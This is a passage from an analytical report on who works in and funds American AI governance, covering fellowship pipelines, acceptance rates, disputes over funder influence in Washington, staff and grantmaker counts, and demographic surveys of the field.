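Because Horizon covers the salary, the perfect placement rate shows only that offices want expert help when somebody else pays for it. Later job offers are better evidence, but Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers. Not all these fellows work in AI governance research. Some work on biotechnology, and one early fellow helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks.

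Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class, then helped to launch Horizon as a separate non-profit. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, Horizon received $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another 46% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend gifts to charities. Tax filings list only the fund, so they don't show how many donors Horizon depends on.

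### Three months at GovAI or IAPS

GovAI and IAPS run shorter fellowships, which more often lead to think tanks. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers $21,000 for three months in Washington. Applicants submit a written application and, if selected, take an automated reasoning test of about 20 minutes. Those who continue do a paid work test and then an interview. GovAI does not require a degree and invites undergraduates and professionals from neighbouring fields. Fellows choose a research project and work on it with a supervisor.

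On the Applied Track, GovAI or a partner organisation proposes the project. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists the UK's AI Security Institute and CLTR among the partners in summer 2026. So someone from communications or advocacy can show their work to a possible employer without first writing a research paper.

IAPS pays senior fellows $24,000 for three months and other fellows $18,000, with $3,000 more for those based in Washington or London, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. All fellows spend two weeks in Washington, then ten weeks working with a mentor, who makes the final decision on whether to take them. IAPS also has an applied track for people from fields such as government, grantmaking or event organising who want to use their existing skills in AI policy. Yvette Bourcicot, formerly a principal deputy assistant secretary of the Army, worked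 with The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, on state AI safety laws.

The senior stipend is equivalent to $96,000 a year, but the fellowship lasts only three months and doesn't guarantee a job afterwards. More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by four to 12 weeks, and IAPS lets a few exceptional candidates participate part-time.

About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The rest are mainly in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. GovAI does not give separate rates for students and experienced professionals, so the figure can't show whether former officials are more likely than recent graduates to stay in the field.

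IAPS's first cohort, in 2024, offers more detail on these moves because IAPS published each fellow's background and next step. Seven of the 12 went on to posts or further fellowships at research and policy groups. Three of those seven, including a former McKinsey consultant, joined The Future Society, where they had worked during the fellowship. A software engineer went to GovAI, and an American foreign affairs analyst with over ten years' experience took another fellowship at RAND. Among the other five, an engineer who had managed projects at Tesla and Apple went to Microsoft. Three, including Christopher Covino, mainly continued earlier work, and the last was still looking for a role in British AI policy.

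For the three who joined The Future Society, the fellowship worked much like a long job trial. It also gave them an advantage over applicants who had not done the fellowship.

### Applications and acceptance rates

Interest in these fellowships has grown quickly. GovAI's *Talent Systems Specialist*, an advert from late 2024, reports that applications per cohort had risen from 300 to 1,500 in a year. By 2026 the full-time programme was receiving nearly 20,000 applications and taking more than 100 participants a year, according to GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff*. IAPS chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants (IAPS, 2025).

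| Fellowship | Applications | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, one cohort, about 2023 | 300 | about 12 | about 4% |
| GovAI, one cohort, 2024 | 1,500 | about 18 | about 1.2% |
| GovAI, whole of 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.4% |
| GovAI, whole of 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.5% |
| GovAI, yearly figure given in 2026 | nearly 20,000 | more than 100 | about 0.5% |
| IAPS, 2025 | over 5,600 | 29 | about 0.5% |

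Some of these rates are rough. The first two assume that GovAI split each year's fellows equally between two cohorts, and the figure of 36 fellows for 2024 is calculated from GovAI's statement that it had 81 fellows in 2025, an increase of 125%. The two figures for applications in 2024 are also hard to reconcile, since two cohorts with 1,500 applications each would total 3,000, not 9,700. A much larger round at the end of the year might explain the gap, but GovAI does not say. Horizon's rate is unknown because the Chronicle and Founders Pledge give the number of fellows but not the number of applicants.

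The number of applications is also an imperfect measure of interest. One person can apply to several cohorts, and the late 2024 advert lists the spread of AI-assisted applications among the problems the new specialist would have to manage. Acceptance rates at GovAI may therefore have fallen more steeply than a serious candidate's chances of being accepted.

### Why a wide pool can produce a narrow intake

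More applicants give an organisation more choice, but whether the people it accepts are more varied depends on how it chooses. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 2,000 of them are insiders who already know the AI safety community. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, but insiders score half a standard deviation higher on average because they know which questions the field considers important. If the organisation accepts the top 4%, insiders take about 165 of the 400 places, or 41%. If it accepts only the top 0.5%, they take about 25 of the 50 places, or 50%.

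Insiders make up a fifth of the pool in both cases. A higher cut-off leaves only people with very high scores, where a small average advantage matters most. GovAI's acceptance rate fell by roughly this much between 2023 and 2025, so any advantage insiders had in its selection could have grown even if the assessors changed nothing.

Whether insiders have such an advantage depends on the criteria. IAPS requires no technical expertise or policy experience, but it calls "demonstrated interest and fluency" in its AI topics a key part of selection. GovAI looks for people seriously interested in using their careers to help the world through the transition to advanced AI. Someone who has spent a year reading about AI risk can probably meet both criteria more easily than an equally able hospital administrator. GovAI's reasoning test should favour insiders less because it does not cover the field,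 although it may favour people who are used to such tests.

Horizon's 2027 advert appeared on Binghamton University's careers site (*Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026), so students with no link to effective altruism could find it. But they still had to compete with people who had prepared for this kind of work.

### The mix of careers at IAPS

IAPS's published biographies give a rough indication of how many of its fellows are senior. The 2024 cohort had no senior grade. In the 2025 cohort, 5 of 29 fellows were senior, according to an automated check by Longterm Wiki (2026), and IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 10 senior fellows among 28. If the 2025 count is right, the senior share roughly doubled in a year, from 17% to 36%.

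The table groups the 2026 fellows by their main earlier career. "Government" includes the armed forces, elected office and international bodies. Students are fellows whose biographies don't list a longer career.

| Main earlier career | Senior fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 9 | 2 |
| Technology, engineering or investment | 0 | 5 |
| Universities and think tanks | 1 | 3 |
| Students | 0 | 8 |

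The whole cohort has a Blau index of 0.71, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four groups. The index is 0.18 for the senior fellows and 0.69 for the other 18. Adding the senior fellows therefore made the cohort slightly more varied, even though they resemble one another. If IAPS later filled its permanent senior posts mainly from this group, the people in those posts would be much less varied than the fellowship cohort.

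Seven of the nine senior fellows from government had worked mainly on defence, security or foreign policy. They include a US Marine Corps pilot, a British diplomat who reported on national security trials in Hong Kong, and a former American Foreign Service officer. The other two are a former senior UNESCO official and a German local politician who chairs a council on digitalisation. None came from an agency that licenses medicines or inspects aircraft, and much the same is true of the field's named appointments. However, one British senior fellow had led work on AI regulation before moving to the AI Security Institute.

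At least six of the 28 had already completed another fellowship or seminar in AI safety or AI governance, and two of the six were senior fellows. Calvin Duff, the British diplomat, had just finished a GovAI fellowship, and Kristina Kempkey, who has more than 20 years' experience in foreign policy and security, had done research at MATS, an AI safety training programme. Three more fellows had worked for or advised government AI safety institutes, so at least nine of the 28 had some earlier contact with the field. Nobody can tell whether such contact helped applicants get in without the same information about the thousands who were rejected.

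The fellows' educational backgrounds varied. Nine of the 28 biographies mention Harvard, Yale, Princeton or Oxford, while others mention Howard University, the University of Louisville and the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Fellows ranged from second-year undergraduates to officials with more than two decades' experience, so their ages probably varied widely too.

GovAI's annual report, IAPS's lists and Founders Pledge's evaluation of Horizon give no figures for gender, ethnicity, age or class. Guessing gender or ethnicity from names and photographs would produce errors that nobody could measure. GovAI piloted a mentorship programme for women in 2025, and its late 2024 advert encouraged women, gender minorities, people of colour and people from outside North America and Western Europe to apply. Without figures for GovAI's cohorts, it is unclear whether these efforts succeeded. Work permit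 rules may limit the range of nationalities, since GovAI's Washington fellowship and IAPS's Washington track require the right to work in the United States, though IAPS also accepts remote fellows from many countries.

### The dispute over fellows in government

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, wrote that an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was covertly influencing AI policy in Washington. The financial ties included Open Philanthropy's 2017 commitment of $30 million to OpenAI and Dustin Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic.

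Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considers it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He called this a conflict of interest and described it as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description best fits the fellows who came directly from large AI companies, though Horizon's known money comes mainly from foundations and donor-advised funds. Zwetsloot answered that former employees of those companies can be quite critical of them.

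The Washington Examiner's later report, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, gives examples of fellows' work. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee supported export controls on advanced technology, and another researched them at the Commerce Department bureau responsible for them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

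These examples show that fellows worked on subjects their funders cared about, but not that the funders changed the outcome. Many national security conservatives support export controls, so Banks could have wanted the bill without any fellow's advice. A fellow who drafts a committee's questions can still influence what its members notice, but that influence would be almost impossible to trace from outside.

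Horizon responds that it takes no policy positions and lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. It told the Examiner that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that host organisations entirely determine fellows' work. It also denies screening applicants for ideology, and its fundraising policy bars money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

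That count shows that both parties want the fellows, but not what the fellows believe. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows' views vary widely, and that some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The source was anonymous and gave no numbers, though readers can check the published essays. Host control is a good answer to the charge that donors give fellows instructions, but a weaker answer to the concern that donors influence which kinds of expert are available, because a congressional office can choose only among the candidates Horizon has selected.

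Critics have also objected to a hire that did not involve Horizon. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, then at the White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow experts from universities and non-profits. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's funding. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies that AI fellows hired under this law might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

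Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. His funding also differed from that of a Horizon placement. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers, not CSET's donors, paid for his White House work.

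## Staff counts: researchers, advocates and the people who fund them

Jason Green-Lowe complained in 2025 that the field's donors employed too few people who understood Congress, which was nearly the opposite of the worry among Horizon's critics that donors had too much influence there. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws. He made the complaint in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, which includes a count of people working on AI governance in the United States and a count of grantmakers at five funders. He had a strong interest in the result, because most of those funders had refused to support CAIP.

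### Researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He worked from organisations' websites, supplemented by LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations associates as advocates. He divided managers between the two groups according to what their staff did, and support staff according to their employer's mix of work.

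The count leaves out government employees, technical safety researchers, most full-time students, and professors without a post at a research or advocacy group. It also leaves out organisations that mainly recruit, raise money or run conferences, and people who want to leave AI entirely to private companies. GovAI's 32 research posts don't count because it is in Britain. Green-Lowe excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and CAIP's own ten, whom he expected to lose their jobs.

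These choices have a limited effect on the ratio of researchers to advocates. Counting Epoch's staff as researchers would raise it to 4.0, and counting all of CAIP's as advocates would lower it to 3.1. Green-Lowe also considered researchers who brief officials themselves. If every researcher spent a tenth of their time on this and was half as effective as a professional advocate, the ratio would be about 2.8.

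Green-Lowe did not publish his list, so it is harder to check whom he included. Some groups prefer to be seen as ordinary think tanks that cover many subjects, and others want to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. Green-Lowe thinks this discretion is misguided, but he feared that publishing names would distract from his argument. He offered to show the list privately to people with a specific objection. Someone else could repeat the count, since all the information was public and the work took him a few hours, but they might disagree with his quick judgements about who works on AI governance.

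The ratio counts people by their current jobs, so it is a poor guide to their careers. Rebecca Hersman, who once ran a Pentagon agency, would count as a researcher if her post at GovAI were in the United States, while a graduate in a first communications job would count as an advocate. If former officials replaced all the field's researchers, the ratio would still be 3.6. Job titles also fit think tanks badly, since the experts Medvetz studied had to both produce research and sell it. Still, the mix of jobs affects who applies, because lobbyists and community organisers have little reason to join a field with few advocacy posts.

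Tax law probably explains part of the imbalance. Americans can deduct gifts to research charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, but these charities may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation such as CAIP can lobby much more freely, but its donors get no deduction. Even a donor with no preference for researchers might therefore end up funding more of them. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *stop donating to AI safety research*, urges donors to fund advocacy anyway, arguing that research is no longer short of money.

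### CAIP's staff and its money

CAIP professionalized in under two years. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience. It made its first professional hires that winter, and many of the volunteers left soon afterwards. By January 2025 it had ten staff. According to Green-Lowe, the three who dealt with Congress had each spent at least a decade on Capitol Hill, and the communications director had advised John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign. Others had worked for AI safety groups, including CAIS.

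Green-Lowe had mixed the two groups deliberately. The people most likely to have shown support for AI safety were philosophers and computer scientists, who seldom knew how to work with Congress, so he hired from both groups and had them learn from one another. He belonged partly to both himself. He had worked outside the early field, as a product safety litigator and an adviser to homeless shelters on federal rules, but he had also been an effective altruist and rationalist for 15 years.

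In 2024 Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding and hiring each person at CAIP and about one hour raising the money to pay them. When CAIP offered lower salaries, it attracted weak candidates. The next year its income fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund all declined to support it, and it closed in mid-2025. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, mostly for salaries and health insurance, so its experienced team depended on large donors, unlike the four volunteers before them.

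### Who works at the funders

For his second count, Green-Lowe read the public biographies and LinkedIn profiles of grantmakers at those four funders and at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP earlier. By his account, these five provide the vast majority of AI safety funding. He focused on the people who handled governance grants where he could identify them, and left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous advisers.

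Green-Lowe defines a political expert as someone who has spent several years working full-time in politics or government and has tried directly to persuade people to adopt a political position. Research on AI governance doesn't count, even at a think tank in Washington. A person with roughly two to four years of advocacy, or with an unclear record, is a "close call" and counts as half an expert. Someone with about a year's experience, perhaps from internships, counts as 15% of an expert. His "academic-style" researchers are people who have mainly read and written long, abstract documents, plus some recent graduates.

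He found one clear expert, five close calls, ten people with minor political experience and 15 researchers. He also counted each close call as half a researcher, and did the same for three of the ten people with minor experience. The totals are:

Political experts = 1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

Researchers = 15 + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 19

That gives 3.8 researchers for every political expert, but the result depends heavily on the weights.

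| Weighting | Political experts | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's weights | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Close calls wholly as experts | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.2 |
| Close calls wholly as researchers | 2.5 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Minor experience adds no expertise | 3.5 | 19 | 5.4 |

Researchers outnumber political experts under every weighting, but defensible ratios range from about two to one to nearly nine to one. Some of the uncertainty comes from cases that were hard to classify, including posts that Longview was still trying to fill. The ratio also leaves out people who fit neither description. The count covers 31 people and vacancies, but the weighted totals for the two groups add up to only 24, so researchers make up about 61% of the 31 and political experts about 16%.

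The definition of expertise matters as much as the weights. Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* is a 2026 advertisement for grantmakers working on global catastrophic risks (GCR), from the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. For its governance team, the funder was particularly interested in people with policy experience, "for example in a government role or at a think tank". A former think tank analyst would have relevant experience by that standard but not by Green-Lowe's. His standard would also exclude many of the former officials whom AI governance groups have hired, such as an intelligence analyst who never had to win anyone's vote.

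Green-Lowe found even less experience of ordinary philanthropy. Six of the grantmakers had worked for charities outside effective altruism, but none had awarded grants for a traditional foundation. He describes a typical career as a couple of years of AI safety research, followed by work at a small EA organisation and then a job with an EA funder. Longview employed someone who had spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a long-established foundation, but that person apparently did not work on Longview's AI team.

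### Whether the backgrounds explain the grants

Green-Lowe thinks the second count explains the first because grantmakers who were once researchers understand research proposals and know the people who write them, so they fund more research, even if they try to be fair. The similarity between the two ratios, 3.6 and 3.8, is weak evidence for this because other reasonable weights would have given 2.2 or 8.6. Causation could also run the other way, since funders who recruit from a field made up mostly of researchers will hire mostly researchers.

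Funders also have reasons for their choices that do not depend on their careers. Open Philanthropy wrote to CAIP that it valued its thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes". It added that money for lobbying groups was scarce and that several other groups were now doing good work. Longview told CAIP that it knew of more promising policy projects than its donors could afford. A commenter on Green-Lowe's fundraising appeal, who works in government relations, suggested that press coverage tying advocacy groups to their funders had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work.

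Luke Muehlhauser leads Coefficient Giving's governance team. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he encouraged people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to argue the case loudly, because he saw a lack of political will as the main obstacle. But he attributed most concrete progress so far, such as export controls on chips, to dozens of people who had worked for years mostly out of public view. Someone who believes this could reasonably prefer a quiet policy institute to a campaigning group, regardless of their own career background.

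Green-Lowe replies that funders with one clear political expert among them were badly placed to judge CAIP's political aptitude. He acknowledges that they consult outsiders, and one adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund told CAIP that they were "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". But he objects that many of these outsiders are junior, such as people on a first fellowship in Congress, and that a funder can ignore a consultant more easily than a colleague. His census does not count consultants, so it understates the political advice funders receive by an unknown amount.

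Green-Lowe sent a draft of the second count to all five funders a week before publishing it. Several grantmakers corrected errors, and one warned that public complaints like his could make it harder to recruit the politically experienced people he wanted them to hire. He conceded that this was possible and kept individual names out of the post. But he argued that the funders' reputation for hiring academic types also deterred such people, and that the best way to correct it was to hire more people from politics. Neither side offers evidence from candidates who were put off.

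### How a few funders can shape hiring

A funder can influence who a grantee hires without choosing anyone itself. If it pays for research but not for lobbying, the grantee will have jobs for researchers and none for lobbyists. Grantees may also hire people whose records they expect a grantmaker to recognise, much as employers rely on referrals and familiar credentials. DiMaggio and Powell would expect this among organisations that depend on the same source of money. It is hard to observe, because a think tank has no reason to record that it chose someone to please a donor.

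Funders also influence hiring more directly. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers look for founders and help them start new organisations, and one of its teams tries to find "the right people for important roles" at the groups it funds. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, good grantmakers use their experience to help grantees improve their plans and meet useful people. Grants also provide most of the funding for 80,000 Hours and for most of the organisations on its job board. So the same few donors can pay for an employer, the site that advertises its vacancies and the training programme that prepares the applicants.

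The amounts are large compared with the budgets of the organisations that receive them. Coefficient Giving's governance team directed more than $140 million in 2025, almost 12 times what GovAI spent that year, though the money also went to advocacy, field-building and technical work such as evaluations. Across Coefficient Giving's work on catastrophic risks, each grantmaker is responsible on average for more than $10 million a year. If the governance team was typical, no more than about 14 people recommended the $140 million. Coefficient Giving reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This saves applicants time but gives more weight to each grantmaker's experience and blind spots.

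Other funders are growing too. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, and *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) projects a total of about $350 million for 2026 by doubling the first-half figure from Longview's website. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. If Coefficient Giving moves the $1 billion it expects to, it will account for about two thirds of what these four give. All these totals cover much more than governance.

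A dispute from around the end of 2024 shows how hard it is to measure a large funder's influence. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. A critic argued that this would discourage people from founding such groups. Muehlhauser replied that his team recommended them to other donors and that it lacked good proposals, not money. But a lack of proposals could mean either that few people wanted to do the work or that those who did expected a refusal. The critic also guessed that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for AI governance, and the critic conceded that the share there could be much lower.

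Coefficient Giving acknowledges part of the problem in its case for new donors, arguing that they could support organisations that Good Ventures is not well placed to fund. It estimates that its recommendations to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spends on AI safety. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its annual letter.

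More donors may not produce a wider range of employers, however. Leicht, in *the flood* (2026), describes a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington, most of which share a narrow set of tactics and have strong incentives to defend their position. He expects newly rich employees of AI companies to find few other groups to support. If they give to the existing ones, those groups will hire more people, chosen by the same managers.

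### The funders' own hiring since 2025

Green-Lowe's census is now out of date. Coefficient Giving brought in an almost entirely new leadership team during 2025, and it had already begun to hire from politics, recruiting Melanie Harris that April. Green-Lowe calls her a genuine political expert, and she is presumably the one clear expert in his count. Longview advertised in June for a specialist in American AI policy, though Green-Lowe noted that a policy researcher could also qualify.

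Coefficient Giving's 2026 advert for its governance team comes much closer to what Green-Lowe had asked for. It sought grantmakers for American policy, preferably based in Washington, and described three kinds of candidate: a strategist who had run or funded advocacy campaigns, an expert in building political coalitions, and a technical specialist who could work with policymakers. If Coefficient Giving hired two experienced advocates and nothing else changed, Green-Lowe's ratio would fall from 3.8 to 2.7.

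Not every advertised post is filled. In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving routinely hired fewer people than planned. It had just extended the deadline for this round because too few people had applied. He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year and said an empty post usually meant the money went unspent for another year.

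The comments on his post showed that some grantmakers had been hired early in their careers. The blogger Scott Alexander recalled Julian Hazell, a former member of Muehlhauser's team, telling him that the shortage was of people with about six years' experience and a focus on AI safety. Muehlhauser partly disagreed, writing that specialist and senior roles usually required several years' work experience but that generalist roles often suited people straight out of university. Four of his hires, including Hazell, had joined during or soon after their studies, and all four had directed large sums in grants within 18 months. He could hire only a limited number of such people because they needed experienced managers.

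Another reader pointed out that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford. The funder that helps other organisations pay for experienced staff has thus filled some of its own influential posts much as the early field did, with young people from a few universities. Green-Lowe's rules would probably class such recruits as researchers. Adding two experienced advocates and two new graduates would bring his ratio to 21 researchers to 7 advocates, or 3.0, so hiring the graduates would offset part of the change from hiring the advocates.

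Alexander also questioned whether grantmaking needed so much preparation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits people who know the community, sometimes including Alexander, to spend a month or two assessing applicants, and they direct millions of dollars. Muehlhauser answered that his team increasingly identified gaps in the field and looked for someone to start an organisation to fill them, which took far more time and knowledge than judging applications. He added that much of the team's success had come from finding founders outside its immediate networks. If that continues, Coefficient Giving may bring more outsiders into the field as heads of new organisations than as grantmakers.

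## Surveys of gender, ethnicity, age and career background

Green-Lowe counted jobs and earlier careers, but nobody seems to have done the same for gender, ethnicity or age. No known survey has tracked the staff of AI governance groups over time, so the only evidence on whether they became more demographically diverse comes from surveys of related groups.

The source closest to AI governance research is a 2023 survey of experts on AI safety and governance, up to a quarter of whom worked at think tanks and other non-profits. A 2026 survey includes 25 governance researchers but lacks the main demographic questions. Figures on applicants to a training programme are less closely related to the field, and surveys of technical researchers are less so again. Surveys of effective altruism as a whole are the furthest from the field, but they are the only sources here with comparable rounds from before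 and after 2022.

### Two surveys of experts

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts how much they agreed with 50 safety practices for companies trying to build AI as capable as people. Fifty-one responded between late April and early May 2023: 32 men (62.7%), 14 women (27.5%) and five people who preferred not to give their gender. All seven authors worked at GovAI, so the invitation list gives some idea of whom one of the field's central groups considered leading experts.

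Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AI companies, 13 at universities, seven at non-profits, six at think tanks and none in government. Some chose more than one option, giving 57 answers in total. The published percentages are calculated from that total, so the figure for AI companies is 43.9%, although 49% of respondents worked at one.

The absence of government employees is weak evidence about professionalization because respondents were asked only about their current work. A former Pentagon official at a think tank would have ticked "think tank". Schuett and colleagues also admit that they probably favoured people they already knew. They suggest that later surveys include more junior people and experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries are also missing from the field's named appointments.

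Men and women gave similar answers, with no statistically significant difference overall or on any single practice. The survey included so few women that it could easily have missed a real difference, but its results give no reason to assume that hiring more women would by itself widen the range of opinion. Answers seemed to vary more by type of employer. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.54 among company staff, 1.36 in think tanks and non-profits, and 1.16 among academics. However, the test for this difference treated each person's many ratings as separate observations, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

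The more recent survey has more detail on careers. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers for *Studying People to Study AI*. They recruited mainly among people who had attended the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and had either published at least one paper or held a senior post. Of the 93, 25 were governance researchers, meaning that their main area was policy, law or economics.

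Of the 93 people Bo and colleagues surveyed, 66 (71%) worked or studied at universities, 18 at non-profits, seven in industry and two in government. About two thirds had a doctorate or were working towards one. Bo and colleagues do not report these figures separately for the 25 governance researchers, and they did not ask about gender, ethnicity or age.

Respondents had an average of 4.4 years' experience of research on AI. Thirty-eight had three years or less, and only six had ten or more. These figures cover only research on AI rather than measuring overall seniority, so a diplomat who spent 20 years abroad and then one year studying AI would count as having one year's experience. Recruiting many such people would lower the average.

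Individual details are available only for the four governance researchers who also gave interviews. Three worked at universities and one was a manager at a non-profit. Two had six years' experience of AI research, one had nine and one had at least ten, so all four had started well before ChatGPT was released. But they volunteered for the interviews, and four people are too few to represent the other 21.

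Neither survey included a question about earlier careers. For occupational homogeneity, then, staff biographies remain better evidence than surveys, despite their gaps.

### Applicants, technical researchers and effective altruists

MATS, the AI safety training programme, has data on the research interests of 719 people who gave their gender when applying for its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts. Interest in AI governance tilted most towards women, while interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, tilted most towards men. MATS suggests that the difference reflects the degrees people take, since women are a majority in the humanities and a minority in physics and software engineering.

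MATS compared the share of women who chose each area with the share of men who did, so its figures do not show that most applicants interested in governance were women. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 250 of them women, if 60% of the women and 40% of the men chose governance, that group would have 150 women and 300 men, making women a third of the total. The MATS figures suggest that governance attracts a less male group than technical research, but they describe applicants, not the people employers hired.

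Courses could be another source of demographic data, but the available figures cover other topics. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports what 61 participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, planned to do next. Most wanted a job, internship or fellowship. The analysis does not give their gender, ethnicity or age.

In two surveys from 2024, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended, and by about two to one among effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. Among alignment researchers with less than six months' experience, the ratio was apparently closer to five to one, but that group was small. A company new to AI safety recruited about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists by advertising on the two communities' online forums, and gave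 $40 to charity for each eligible response.

In the same surveys, about 55% of the alignment researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. Only four alignment researchers and two effective altruists identified as conservative. Many others described their politics in their own words, and the company grouped most of them as "other", so respondents who did not identify as conservative did not necessarily share the same politics.

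One reader doubted that the surveys had reached serious researchers and expected the respondents to be mostly junior people with time to spare. The company replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The organisations named included OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, but not GovAI or IAPS. The sample is therefore weak evidence about governance, even if it represented alignment research well.

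The EA Survey, run by Rethink Priorities, is much larger. Its latest full round appears to be from 2024. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan's digest of answers from about 1,850 people, still relies on that round. The table uses 2020 as a baseline.

| EA Survey | People who gave their gender | Men | Women | White | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
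| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% | 27 |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% | 29 |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% | 31 |

The share of women was almost the same in 2024 as in 2020, while the share of white respondents fell by 6.5 percentage points. About 40% fewer people gave their gender in 2024 than in 2022, so some of the changes between rounds may reflect who stopped answering. The survey also covers many people who will never work on AI policy. Even among respondents highly involved in effective altruism, only about one in eight was pursuing a career in government or policy. Experienced professionals who joined a think tank without joining the movement would have little reason to take the survey.

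### How uncertain a small sample is

Fourteen women among 51 respondents is 27.5%, close to women's share of new American hires into AI occupations in 2025, which The Persistent puts at 26%. But 51 people is a small sample, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

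Here p is the observed share (14/51, or 0.275), n is the number of respondents (51) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.290 ± 0.119, or roughly 17% to 41%.

In the earlier hypothetical field of 200 people, hiring 100 typical British civil servants raised the share of women from 25% to 34.9%. Both figures lie well inside that range, so a survey of this size could not detect the change.

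Repeating the survey would do little to show whether the share of women had changed. If a second survey of 51 people found 21 women (41%), the apparent rise would be nearly 14 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 32. Each survey would need about 340 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27.5% to 37.5%, but by Green-Lowe's count, all of American AI governance employed the equivalent of only about 258 full-time researchers and advocates.

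The interval also assumes a random sample, but Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, and 41 of the 92 did not reply. If the five respondents who withheld their gender were all women, the share of women would be 37%.

A full count suits a field this small better than a sample. If every employer reported the gender of its staff each year, the figures would have no sampling error, and even a change of a few people would be visible.

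### Why the surveys are hard to compare

Women made up 27% of respondents in the 2023 expert survey and about 10% in the 2024 survey of alignment researchers. The gap more likely reflects differences in who was surveyed than a decline over one year. The first survey deliberately included governance experts from several sectors, while the second was for technical researchers who read certain forums.

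In the 2024 EA Survey, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5% on the right. The company's smaller survey of the same movement that year put the progressive share at about 80%. The gap is larger than chance alone would normally produce, but the company's survey left out alignment researchers, who were less progressive, and "progressive" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "left".

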